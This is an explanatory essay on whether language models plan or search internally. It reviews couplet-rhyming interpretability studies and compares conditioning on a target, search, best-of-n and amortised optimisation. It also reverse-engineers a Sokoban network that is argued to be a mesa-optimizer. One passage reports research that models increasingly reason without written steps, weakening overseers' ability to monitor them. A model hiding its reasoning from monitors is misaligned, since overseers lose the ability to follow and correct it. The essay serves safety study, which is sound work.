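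Hanna and Ameisen found a few couplets in which Qwen3 14B had active features for a particular word before writing it, such as a feature for "night" that was active before "in the night". To test whether such features could shape a sentence, the researchers activated them while models continued fragments of children's stories. In one continuation, a girl who had originally "saw a cat and started to follow it" instead "saw a cat in the night". In the best model, only about 10% of attempts produced the word in a coherent sentence with suitable wording before it.

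### A model that sometimes plans and sometimes improvises

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish planning from improvisation automatically. They count a model as planning if it has a feature that promotes a particular later token, and if suppressing that feature changes the next token, removes the later token from the output, and changes at least one token between them. If a feature affects the later token only just before the model writes it, they call the result improvisation.

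Gemma 2 2B continued the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both requirements at any point in the line. Features for sounds contributed to "habit", as did features for compulsion, which respond to phrases such as "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" itself mattered only at the last step. The rhyme fits the first line in both sound and sense, but the model apparently did not plan it.

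This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' claim that even models with 1 billion parameters plan their rhymes, but the two teams looked for different things. A feature for the sound "-it" can change the rhyme family without promoting any particular word, in which case it would pass the steering test but fail the test for a specific word. Nainani and colleagues also examined only the features they could extract from the MLP layers, so they could have missed a plan that the attention heads carried.

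On short programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. Of the first 60 problems it could solve, Nainani and colleagues labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 got neither label, often because suppressing a feature produced nonsense or because the later token already appeared in the prompt. In one of the planning cases, the program has to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

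The base version of the model, which was not trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been planning problems only about 1.3% of the time, but the planning problems may simply have been harder. In one failure, while writing a formula, the base model had features for two competing tokens, a correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and it followed the minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. Two targets being active at once is therefore not enough to show that the model checked which one worked.

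### How the findings sort

The table lists the most demanding kind of rhyme planning for which there is causal evidence in each model. A model may do more than the experiments detected.

| Model | What it appears to do in couplets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Reads the constraint from the input | Features for "habit" matter only at the last step (Nainani and colleagues) |
| Qwen3 (up to 32B) | Reads the constraint from the input; occasional targets for single words over short phrases at 14B | Copying the line break has almost no effect (Ma and Rui); attention fetches the sound late in the line (Hanna and Ameisen) |
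| Llama 3.1 70B | Reads the constraint from the input | Copying the line break has almost no effect (Ma and Rui) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Holds a rhyme family | Steering works at the line break, but only weakly for single words (Maar and colleagues) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Holds a rhyme family; some control over single words | Copying the line break redirects 63% of lines (Ma and Rui); steering shifts single words by up to 50% (Maar and colleagues) |
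| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Holds a specific word | Suppressing "rabbit" or injecting "green" changes the line (the Anthropic study) |

The distinction between reading the input and holding a rhyme family is less sharp than it looks in the table. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break, it could still rhyme and lead up to the rhyme by attending to the last word of the first line. It could also do this with the line break alone. Its rhyming got much worse only when both positions were blocked, and it was best when the model could attend to both. The model seems to keep a copy of the rhyme information at the line break, and to use the original or the copy, whichever is available.

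The evidence about specific words is also the hardest to compare across studies. The Haiku study used learned features, which can pick out a single word such as "rabbit". Maar and colleagues mostly steered with averages over many lines, which blur individual words together, and Ma and Rui counted only whether the rhyme changed, not which word the model chose. Some of the difference between Haiku and the Gemma models may therefore come from the methods used.

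### Size, training and current models

Larger models did better on most of these tests, but size alone doesn't determine how a model rhymes. Ma and Rui found the handoff in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters but not in a Llama model with 70 billion. They could not say what distinguishes the two.

Training may matter as much. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally rhyme and plan better than their base versions. Results for Qwen3 are mixed. Hanna and Ameisen report that most of the base models are slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the instruction-trained models are much better at choosing between "is" and "are". They also found that the models use different mechanisms to choose articles and to complete couplets, which is relevant to whether a model could plan for an unfamiliar goal.

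Hanna and Ameisen suggest why ordinary training gives models little incentive to plan backward. During pretraining, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then sees the correct one. If it wrongly predicts "a", the text supplies "an", and the model can then predict "accountant" with no further penalty. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, so preparing early helps it more. None of the four studies tested this hypothesis. If it is right, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning should plan backward more than the models in those studies did.

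All the open models in the four studies date from 2024 or 2025, so they are roughly one and a half to two and a half years old as of December 2026. They are also far weaker than current models at reasoning without writing out the steps. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers follow a model's behaviour are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

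One of its measurements concerns mathematics problems that a model must answer without written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for a person, and they don't show how long the model spends.

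*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, links this ability to pretraining. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some changes in architecture help too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post, collects further evidence for the link and cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes its activity through the same layers several times before it writes a token, which gives it more steps to compare possibilities internally.

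These results make it risky to assume that current models share the limits of Qwen3 and Llama 3. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning has far more unwritten computation available than a couplet needs. But the results only measure how hard a problem the model can solve, not whether it searches for the answer. To find out, researchers would have to run interventions inside a current model like those on Gemma and Qwen3.

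## Conditioning on a target and searching over plans as algorithms

Such interventions are informative only if search and its alternatives would produce different results. Conditioning on a target and searching over plans are both simple enough to write out in full, which makes it possible to work out where their results would differ.

### Two ways to write a line

Let x be the first line of a couplet, y a possible second line, and t the word on which y ends. Target-first generation picks the ending and then writes toward it:

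```
function target_first(x):
    t = sample from p(t | x)       # choose an ending
    y = sample from p(y | x, t)    # write a line that leads to it
    return y
```

Both steps draw from distributions that the model learned in training. The first gives the chance of choosing target t after reading x, and the second gives the chance of writing line y once the model has its target. The model writes y one word at a time, using the context, the target and the words so far, which is goal-conditioned generation. The overall chance of a line is a sum over targets:

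$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

Nothing in this procedure scores a line. Search needs a score U(y), which might measure how well the line rhymes, scans and makes sense:

```
function search(x):
    best_line = none
    best_score = minus infinity
    for each possible target t:
        for each line y that ends in t:
            if U(y) > best_score:
                best_line = y
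                best_score = U(y)
    return best_line
```

Here the model doesn't settle on a target until it has compared the lines. A target is worth as much as the best line that can reach it, and search ends on the target that is worth most:

$$V(t) = \max_{y \text{ ending in } t} U(y), \qquad t^* = \arg\max_t V(t)$$

Suppose that "rabbit" has a prior probability of 0.6 and its best line has a quality of 0.5, while "habit" has a prior of 0.4 and its best line has a quality of 0.9. Nobody has measured these quantities in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Target-first generation ends on "rabbit" 60% of the time, or every time if the model always takes the most likely target. Search ends on "habit" every time, because it doesn't use the priors. Even if target-first generation always found the best line for its target, its average quality would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, compared with 0.9 for search.

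Most of the experiments on Haiku measured how the model writes once it has a target, t. Injecting "green" at the line break sets t directly, so the next line is a sample from something like p(y | x, t). Conditioning and search differ in how the model arrives at t without this intervention.

### Conditioning on success

Target-first generation conditions on a word, and a word carries no information about quality. A model could instead condition on success. Suppose that every line either meets some goal or fails to, and that its chance of meeting the goal is proportional to exp(U(y)/β). The number β is a temperature. When it is low, small differences in quality make a large difference to the chance of success. If a model wrote lines in its usual way and threw away the failures, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the lines that remain:

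$$p^*(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\exp(U(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all lines, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To apply this to the example, treat each target's best line as the only way to reach it. The odds of "habit" over "rabbit" are then

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{0.9 - 0.5}{\beta}\right)$$

At β = 0.1 the odds are about 36 to 1, so "habit" has a probability of about 0.97. At β = 1 the odds are almost even, and the probability is about 0.50. It approaches 1 as β approaches zero, which matches the result of search, and falls toward the prior of 0.4 as β grows. One formula therefore covers the range from target-first generation to search.

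The simplification hides one difference. A target usually has many lines, and exact conditioning weighs all of them:

$$p^*(t) \propto p(t \mid x) \sum_y p(y \mid x, t)\,\exp(U(y)/\beta)$$

Suppose that one "habit" line in 100 has a quality of 0.9 and the rest have 0.2, while every "rabbit" line has 0.5. Search still ends on "habit", because one good line is enough. Conditioning at β = 0.1 now gives "habit" a probability of only 0.28, because the good line is rare. At β = 0.05 the probability rises to 0.95.

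The same distribution has another description, which comes from reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With U as the reward, the objective for a new distribution π is

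$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$$

Substituting the definition of p* gives the second form. Since Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when π equals p*. At β = 1 in the example, always writing the "habit" line scores about −0.02, because the penalty is larger than the gain in quality. Leaving the prior unchanged scores 0.66, and p* scores 0.68.

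Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use this result to argue that fine-tuning with the penalty is a form of inference. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the sequence with the highest reward. They also distinguish defining the distribution a developer wants from finding a way to sample from it, for example by fine-tuning or by generating samples and filtering them. So even if a model's couplets matched p* perfectly, we could not tell from the match whether the model compares lines as it writes. "Maximising quality" and "predicting successful lines" may be descriptions of the same outputs.

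### Planning as inference

Researchers in control theory and robotics have long used this equivalence to turn planning problems into probability problems. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard version. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). An extra yes-or-no variable marks the step as "optimal" with probability exp(r(s, a)). To plan, the agent assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions it took.

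The calculation starts from the last step and moves backward. When each action has only one possible result, s′, it uses two equations:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including everything that can follow it. V(s) is the value of the state, a soft version of the maximum over its actions. If the actions have values of 5 and 9, the soft maximum is 9.02, almost the same as the ordinary maximum. If the values are 0.5 and 0.9, it is 1.41, because two similar options are worth more together than either alone. The agent chooses each action with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

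In a couplet, the state is the text so far and an action is the next word. Adding a word always has the same result, so this method avoids a problem that Levine describes. In random environments, it is too optimistic because one very good outcome can dominate the value of a risky action. For the couplet, the reward for each word can be its log-probability, with U(y)/β added for the last word. The backward pass then computes p* exactly. It is also hard to distinguish from search, because it evaluates what each choice could lead to and uses those values to make the choice.

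Exact inference is therefore no easier than exact search. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ eight-token lines, far too many to enumerate. Any real system has to approximate, and whether it searches depends on the approximation method it uses.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show how much an early choice can depend on this. They compare two ways of making a language model favour its most probable outputs. Low-temperature sampling raises the probability of each next token to a power α and rescales. Power sampling does the same to whole sequences. For a token that begins several possible continuations, the two weights are

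$$w_{\text{low-temp}} = \Big(\sum_{\text{futures}} p\Big)^{\alpha}, \qquad w_{\text{power}} = \sum_{\text{futures}} p^{\alpha}$$

where each p is the probability of a complete sequence. Suppose that the first word of a line commits it to an ending. The opening for "rabbit" leads to three equally likely lines with a probability of 0.2 each, and the opening for "habit" leads to a single line with 0.4. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives the openings weights of 0.36 and 0.16, so it chooses "habit" 31% of the time. Power sampling gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.16, so it chooses "habit" 57% of the time. Only power sampling takes account of how the probability is spread over the futures.

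Power sampling is a case of conditioning on success, with the log-probability of a line as its quality and β = 1/(α − 1). Doing it exactly would require summing over all possible completions at every step (*Scalable Power Sampling*, 2026). Karan and Du approximate it with an algorithm that writes some text, then repeatedly picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how it compares with the old one. On small open models, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems and beat it on a programming test, with no extra training. Comparing alternatives when a problem arrives can thus produce improvements that developers usually build into a model's weights.

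### Direct and amortised optimisation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives these two routes names. Writing as beren, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, he defines direct optimisation as computing the best response to a new situation on the spot, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves. Amortised optimisation learns a function from many examples of problems and good solutions, and then applies that function to new problems. The name comes from spreading a cost over time: training is expensive, but each later answer is cheap. The post's formulas concern estimating a probability distribution, and a commenter objected that they don't obviously describe planning. In the simpler form the commenter suggested, adapted to couplets, the two are

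$$y_{\text{direct}}(x) = \arg\max_y U(x, y), \qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(y^*(x),\, f_\phi(x)\big)\big]$$

Here f is a network with weights φ, y*(x) is a good solution to problem x, and L measures how far the network's answer is from that solution. The maximisation on the left runs for every new problem, while the minimisation on the right runs once, during training. After that, the network only has to compute f(x).

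This explains how target-first generation can give the same answers as search. Suppose developers train a model on couplets with a reward for quality and a KL penalty at β = 0.1. Whenever the model ends a line on "habit", it earns more reward, and training makes "habit" a little more likely after similar first lines. If training reaches its optimum, p("habit" | x) is 0.97. The finished model can draw its target from that distribution without evaluating any lines, and its choice will almost always match the result of a search. It benefits from comparisons between lines that the base optimizer made during training.

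Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove a general version of this. An energy-based model gives a single score to each complete sequence, so its choices automatically reflect the whole. An ordinary language model scores one token at a time. They show that any model of the first kind has an exact counterpart of the second kind, in which the score of a token is

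$$q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s')$$

This has the same form as the equation for Q in planning as inference. A next-token model can therefore fully account for the future if its scores already include the value of everything that might follow. Explicitly carrying out the conversion would take exponentially long, but it isn't necessary. Blondel and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same data in tiny artificial languages, where exact calculation is possible, and the models' errors converged to the same minimum.

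The proof assumes a model that can represent any function and training that finds the best one. A real network has to estimate V(s′) from the text so far, and the proof does not show how hard that is to learn. Small errors can also add up over a long sequence. Blondel and colleagues bound the divergence between the two models by twice the sequence length times the largest error in any token's score. For some problems, the only practical way to compute V might be to work through possible continuations, in which case a network that learned V would contain a search.

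Millidge described the mesa-optimizer question as whether training an amortised optimizer tends to create a direct optimizer inside it. He thought this would be difficult in current networks, because each token gets a fixed number of layers and tree search needs repetition and branching, but he was uncertain. One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires. Millidge also noted that a search could run across many tokens, using the text the model writes to carry information from one step to the next. The fixed-depth argument is weaker for looped transformers, which reuse their layers, and it does not rule out a shallow comparison of two or three candidates.

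An earlier paper by Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, also distinguishes choosing one action at a time from choosing a whole sequence. Most planning algorithms optimise a sequence afresh for each problem, while most learned policies are amortised and choose single actions. Almost none of the algorithms they surveyed were amortised and chose whole sequences, using a learned mapping from a situation directly to a plan. They compared this kind of mapping to the fixed action patterns of animals, in which a stimulus triggers a whole routine. Target-first generation comes close to this, but the target fixes only the end of the line, and the model still has to choose the words leading up to it.

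### Best-of-n sampling and beam search

Many systems combine the two kinds of optimisation. In AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, learned networks suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. The simplest combination for language models is best-of-n sampling:

```
function best_of_n(x, n):
    lines = n independent samples from target_first(x)
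    return the line in lines with the highest U
```

Searching over plans meets all four requirements that Hubinger and colleagues set for an optimizer: candidates, an objective, evaluation, and selection by score. A program outside the network usually compares the candidates, so the whole system searches even if the network does not.

If each target always yields its best line, best-of-n ends on "habit" unless all n samples end on "rabbit", so the probability of "habit" is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula. If no two lines have the same score, then

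$$p_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

where F(y) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The table applies each procedure to the illustrative couplet.

| Procedure | Probability of "habit" |
|---|---|
| Target-first generation | 0.40 |
| Conditioning on success, β = 1 | 0.50 |
| Best of 2 | 0.64 |
| Conditioning on success, β = 0.1 | 0.97 |
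| Best of 7 | 0.97 |
| Full search | 1.00 |

An observer who saw only finished couplets could not tell best-of-7 from conditioning at β = 0.1, or either of them from an amortised model trained to the same distribution. When there are many possible lines and each is improbable, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a line by about nF(y)ⁿ⁻¹, a factor that also appears in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). Conditioning on success would multiply it by exactly the same factor if the quality of a line were the logarithm of F(y) and β were 1/(n − 1). So best-of-n, which is plainly a search, produces the same outputs as conditioning on a slightly different goal.

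Best-of-n is a weak search, however. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between its outputs and the original model's is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers had often treated as exact. This limit is 1.6 bits for seven samples and rises by just under one bit each time n doubles. In the couplet example, the actual divergence for seven samples is about 1.1 bits.

It also cannot select a line that the model never proposes. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version that chooses among the n samples with probability proportional to exp(U/β), and proves that its distribution approaches p* with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But finding the single best output reliably requires n to exceed one divided by the chance of sampling it. If only one "habit" line in 100 is good, a sample produces that line 0.4% of the time. The chance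 of seeing it at least once is 63% with 250 samples and reaches 95% with about 750.

Beam search reduces this waste by comparing lines before they are complete:

```
function beam_search(x, k):
    beam = [the empty line]
    while beam contains an unfinished line:
        extend each unfinished line by every possible next word
        score all the results
        beam = the k highest-scoring lines
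    return the highest-scoring line in beam
```

The saving can be very large. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a simplified case in which the words of a sequence are independent and its quality is the average quality of its words. Suppose a line has eight words and each sampled word is good half the time. Five samples of the whole line include a perfect line only 2% of the time. Sampling each word five times and keeping the best one for each position also takes 40 words, but gives a perfect line 78% of the time.

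In verse, however, the value of an early word depends on where the line is going. A beam search that scores unfinished lines by their probability so far may drop every opening that leads to the good ending, "habit". If the score instead reflected the best line each opening could still become, a beam width of one would be enough, and the model would never have to hold two alternatives. So a model needs little or no search if its learned estimates of V are accurate, but a lot if they are poor.

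### Where the two procedures come apart

A well-trained amortised model can match search on couplets like those in its training data, so the differences between the two must appear outside the model's usual outputs.

Target-first generation and search differ in how much computation they need. Target-first generation writes one line, however many targets are available. A search over K targets with m lines each has to evaluate K × m lines, so two targets with 100 lines each require drafting 1,600 words to produce one eight-word line. A network that searched internally could compress its drafts, but it would still have to do some work for each candidate. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues observe in *Thinking into the Future* that ordinary next-token models spend the same computation on every token, a single pass through the network, so the time such a model takes doesn't show whether it searched.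 It would be more useful to test how its choices change with the computation available. Extra passes or layers let a search consider more candidates, which should improve its choices most where good lines are rare. But extra computation also helps with tasks that don't involve comparing candidates, such as long arithmetic, so an improvement would not be enough to identify a search.

The clearest difference is whether the choice of target depends on what would come after it. With p* and one line per target, the log-odds of "habit" are

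$$\log\frac{p^*(\text{habit})}{p^*(\text{rabbit})} = \log\frac{p(\text{habit} \mid x)}{p(\text{rabbit} \mid x)} + \frac{V(\text{habit}) - V(\text{rabbit})}{\beta}$$

Suppose the quality of the best "habit" line falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while the first line stays the same. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of "habit" fall by 6, and its probability drops from 0.97 to 0.08. Full search also switches to "rabbit". In target-first generation, the first line influences the target and the target influences the second line, but the second line can't influence the target. The model therefore still picks "habit" as often as before and then writes a poor line. This is true even if training has already raised p("habit" | x) to 0.97, because that number reflects how good "habit" lines were in training.

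If the spoiling condition appears in the prompt, such as an instruction to avoid the word "powerful", it is part of x, and an amortised model may have learned to account for it, so a change of target would be ambiguous. A transformer also cannot send information from later tokens back to earlier ones. If Haiku chose "rabbit" at the line break by comparing lines, the comparison had to be complete at or before the line break, in layers below the one where the choice takes effect, and some representation of how each line would turn out had to be present there too.

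Amortised models and direct optimizers also differ on unfamiliar problems. An amortised model is accurate to the extent that new problems resemble its training data, while a direct optimizer works out a solution to each new problem. According to Millidge, with unlimited computation a direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortised model would reproduce the distribution of solutions in its data. If 60% of the training couplets end on "rabbit", a perfect amortised model also ends on "rabbit" 60% of the time, however good the other endings are. The difference is smaller for a model trained by reinforcement learning. As another commenter pointed out, such a model can use extra computation to gather experience, which may come to include the solutions a direct optimizer would have found.

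Success or failure on unfamiliar problems therefore doesn't prove whether a model searches. A model that doesn't search can succeed because learned mappings generalise to some extent, and one that does can fail because its proposals or scores are poor on new problems. The relevant measure for proposals is coverage, which *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defines by how much more probable the ideal outputs are under an ideal policy than under the model that generates the candidates. If a model produces the right kind of line only once in a million attempts, best-of-n will rarely have one to select.

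Scoring errors do more damage as the search grows stronger. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the success of methods like best-of-n depends on how accurately the scorer reflects true quality and how the candidates' scores are distributed. Suppose that one line in 1,000 is nonsense that the scorer mistakenly ranks above everything else. Best-of-10 returns nonsense about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it about 63% of the time. Target-first generation doesn't use the scorer, so it produces nonsense in only about one line in 1,000.

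## A Sokoban-playing network that builds, prunes and selects plans

The difference between search and conditioning is easiest to check in a network small enough for researchers to follow its plans square by square. The best-understood example plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the network's algorithm and concluded that the network is a mesa-optimizer. A version of the work appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

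### The game and the network

A Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable. Even a sensible-looking move, such as pushing the first box onto the nearest target, can block the way for the others. The network trained on 10×10 boards with four boxes and four targets. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for each box it took off a target and 0.1 points for each step.

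The design comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), which tested whether agents could behave like planners without a built-in planner. The network has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. To update the number at a square, the network takes a weighted sum of the numbers on that square and its immediate neighbours. The weights, called a kernel, are the same everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, making nine rounds of updating. It carries the results over to the next move.

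The network trained for about 2 billion steps of play on 900,000 levels, while gradient descent adjusted its 1.29 million weights to earn more reward. Its designers didn't give it a simulator of the game or a tree search like TreeQN's, so any search it does came from training.

Its behaviour suggests that it might. When researchers show the network the starting position several times before letting it move, it solves more levels. Taufeeque and colleagues report these solve rates:

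| Difficulty of levels | No extra time | Six extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% |

The 4.7-percentage-point gain on medium levels is a net figure, because extra time also makes the network fail some levels it would otherwise have solved.

The network learned to gain computation time by walking in circles, which it often does before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that letting the network compute for six steps without penalty before its first move eliminated about 75% of the early circling. When they trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those networks replaced much of the circling with waiting.

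These results leave open what the network does with the extra time.

### Where the network stores its plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a separately trained network of the same design. They trained small probes to predict, from the network's activity at one square, which direction it would next push a box off that square. Across the whole board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

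To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels in which one box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. They added activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed the box toward the long one. In the last layer, this made the network solve the level by the long route 81% of the time, compared with 4% for random changes of similar size. The representations the probes found therefore affect the network's behaviour. The evidence that the network also evaluates its plans was weaker, and came from examples in which a decoded route ran into an obstacle and the network then replaced it with a longer one.

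Taufeeque and colleagues found a simpler representation, in which single channels stand for single directions. If a "box down" channel is strongly active at a square, the network's plan includes pushing a box down from that square. A plan is a chain of such squares, each leading to the next. The researchers call channels of this kind path channels and count 59 among the network's 96, including some for the player's movements and some that combine several directions. The other 37 mostly mark targets or the next move, or have no clear meaning.

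Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan two different moves for one square. If one box has to move right from a square and a later box has to move down from it, the network keeps the "down" move in a long-term channel until the first box has passed.

When the researchers edited the box-movement channels to indicate a different move, the network made that move 86% of the time. To test which channels carry the plan from one step to the next, they replaced the accumulated activity in a chosen group of channels with what the network would have computed from the previous position alone, starting from a blank memory. Those channels could still respond to the board, but they lost anything built up earlier.

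Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the fairer comparison is with a random set of 37 path channels, where the reduction was 41.3%. Most of the memory that matters for solving levels is therefore in the path channels, though the others clearly hold some.

### How a path grows, dies or wins

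Stripped of its details, the algorithm looks like this:

```
start a short path at every box and every target
in each round of updating:
    extend each path by one square, straight on or round a corner
    where a path runs into a wall, send negative activity back along it
    where two directions compete for a square, let the stronger suppress the weaker
move the player according to the surviving path
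```

The network does all of this with one kind of update. Taufeeque and colleagues show that a channel's new activity h is approximately

$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

where ⊙ means multiplying square by square and μ is a constant. The network computes i, j and o at each square from the board and from nearby activity. The values of i and o lie between −1 and 1, and j lies between 0 and 1. The approximation ignores most of a second memory that the network also keeps, and removing that memory lowers performance by about 21%.

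The network's kernels extend paths across the board. Some pass activity from a square to the next one in the direction of the move. In a "box right" channel, for example, activity spreads to the square on the right, where the box would arrive. Others spread activity the opposite way, so a path can also grow backward from a target. The forward and backward paths can meet in the middle, as in bidirectional search, a standard method for finding routes. Other kernels start a new direction where a path can turn. Together, the kernels encode where each move leads, which amounts to part of a model of the game.

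**Pruning.** At a wall, o can become strongly negative. If the tanh term is 0.6, changing o from 0.5 to −0.5 changes the activity from 0.3 to −0.3. The kernels that extended the path then carry this negative activity back along it and weaken the activity at earlier squares.

The researchers followed this in a 20×20 level where a path growing backward from the target reaches a junction. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so the path continues straight, turns at a wall and then hits another wall. Negative activity travels back toward the junction and weakens that branch. The other branch then becomes active and eventually connects with the path growing from the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the dead end to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned a route through the wall.

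They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when a planned square next to a negative one had lost more than half its activity in a single step. Forcing the negative square to be positive prevented the loss 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activity in short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

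**Selection.** Short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square. For instance, a strong "right" signal can push j for "down" toward zero, which keeps "down" inactive there. In a level with two equally good routes, down-then-right and right-then-down, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers set the connections between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

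Training produced this competition early. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it by comparing the average weight from each direction to itself, $w_{\text{self}}$, with the average weight between different directions, $w_{\text{cross}}$:

$$\frac{w_{\text{self}} - w_{\text{cross}}}{|w_{\text{self}}| + |w_{\text{cross}}|}$$

The result is 1 when directions reinforce themselves and inhibit each other. It started near −1 and reached 1 after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed the same kinds of channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of inhibition.

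### Larger boards

The same kernels operate on every square, so in principle the algorithm should work on boards of any size. The part of the network that turns the plan into a move fits only 10×10 boards, but researchers can replace it with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer. The 2024 study found that the network with this probe solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than 10 squares wide and tall.

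One reason for the failures is that activity fades as a path gets longer. On a 40×40 version of the dead-end level, the original network could not extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the plan by a constant let the network solve the level. The main text of *Interpreting learned search* gives the constant as 1.4, but an appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop with 1.4, so 1.2 is probably right. The same change raised the size of the largest zigzag corridor level the network could solve from 15×15 to 25×25.

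This is good evidence that the network builds routes instead of recalling them. If it had memorised responses to 10×10 boards, making its weights 20% larger would be unlikely to let it solve a board with 16 times the area. The result is weaker evidence about how well the network copes with unfamiliar problems by itself, since the researchers had to change its weights.

### The mesa-optimizer claim

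Taufeeque and colleagues say their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes this network from transformers that, according to earlier research, perform linear regression on examples in their input. Those transformers may optimise something, but they don't act in an environment. In the conference talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues repeat the claim, though they describe what they found as only "sort of a value function".

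In contrast, the 2024 study, by several of the same researchers, had concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. The researchers had looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. The thinking time a level required also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

The later work could reconcile these results. In it, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activity marking a move as part of a path also acts as the move's value, so a probe for a separate score would miss it. Whether having such a built-in score makes the network an optimizer depends on the four requirements drawn from Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

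The network has a space of candidates because it represents competing routes at the same time, as the level with two equal routes shows. Each candidate is a route for a single box, often incomplete, rather than a solution to the whole level. Such candidates are enough to meet the definition, which also covers local searches.

**Evaluation.** The network's activity along a path fades when the path reaches a wall, but not when researchers reverse the signal at the wall. The end of a route therefore affects how the network treats its beginning, which counts directly against target-first generation.

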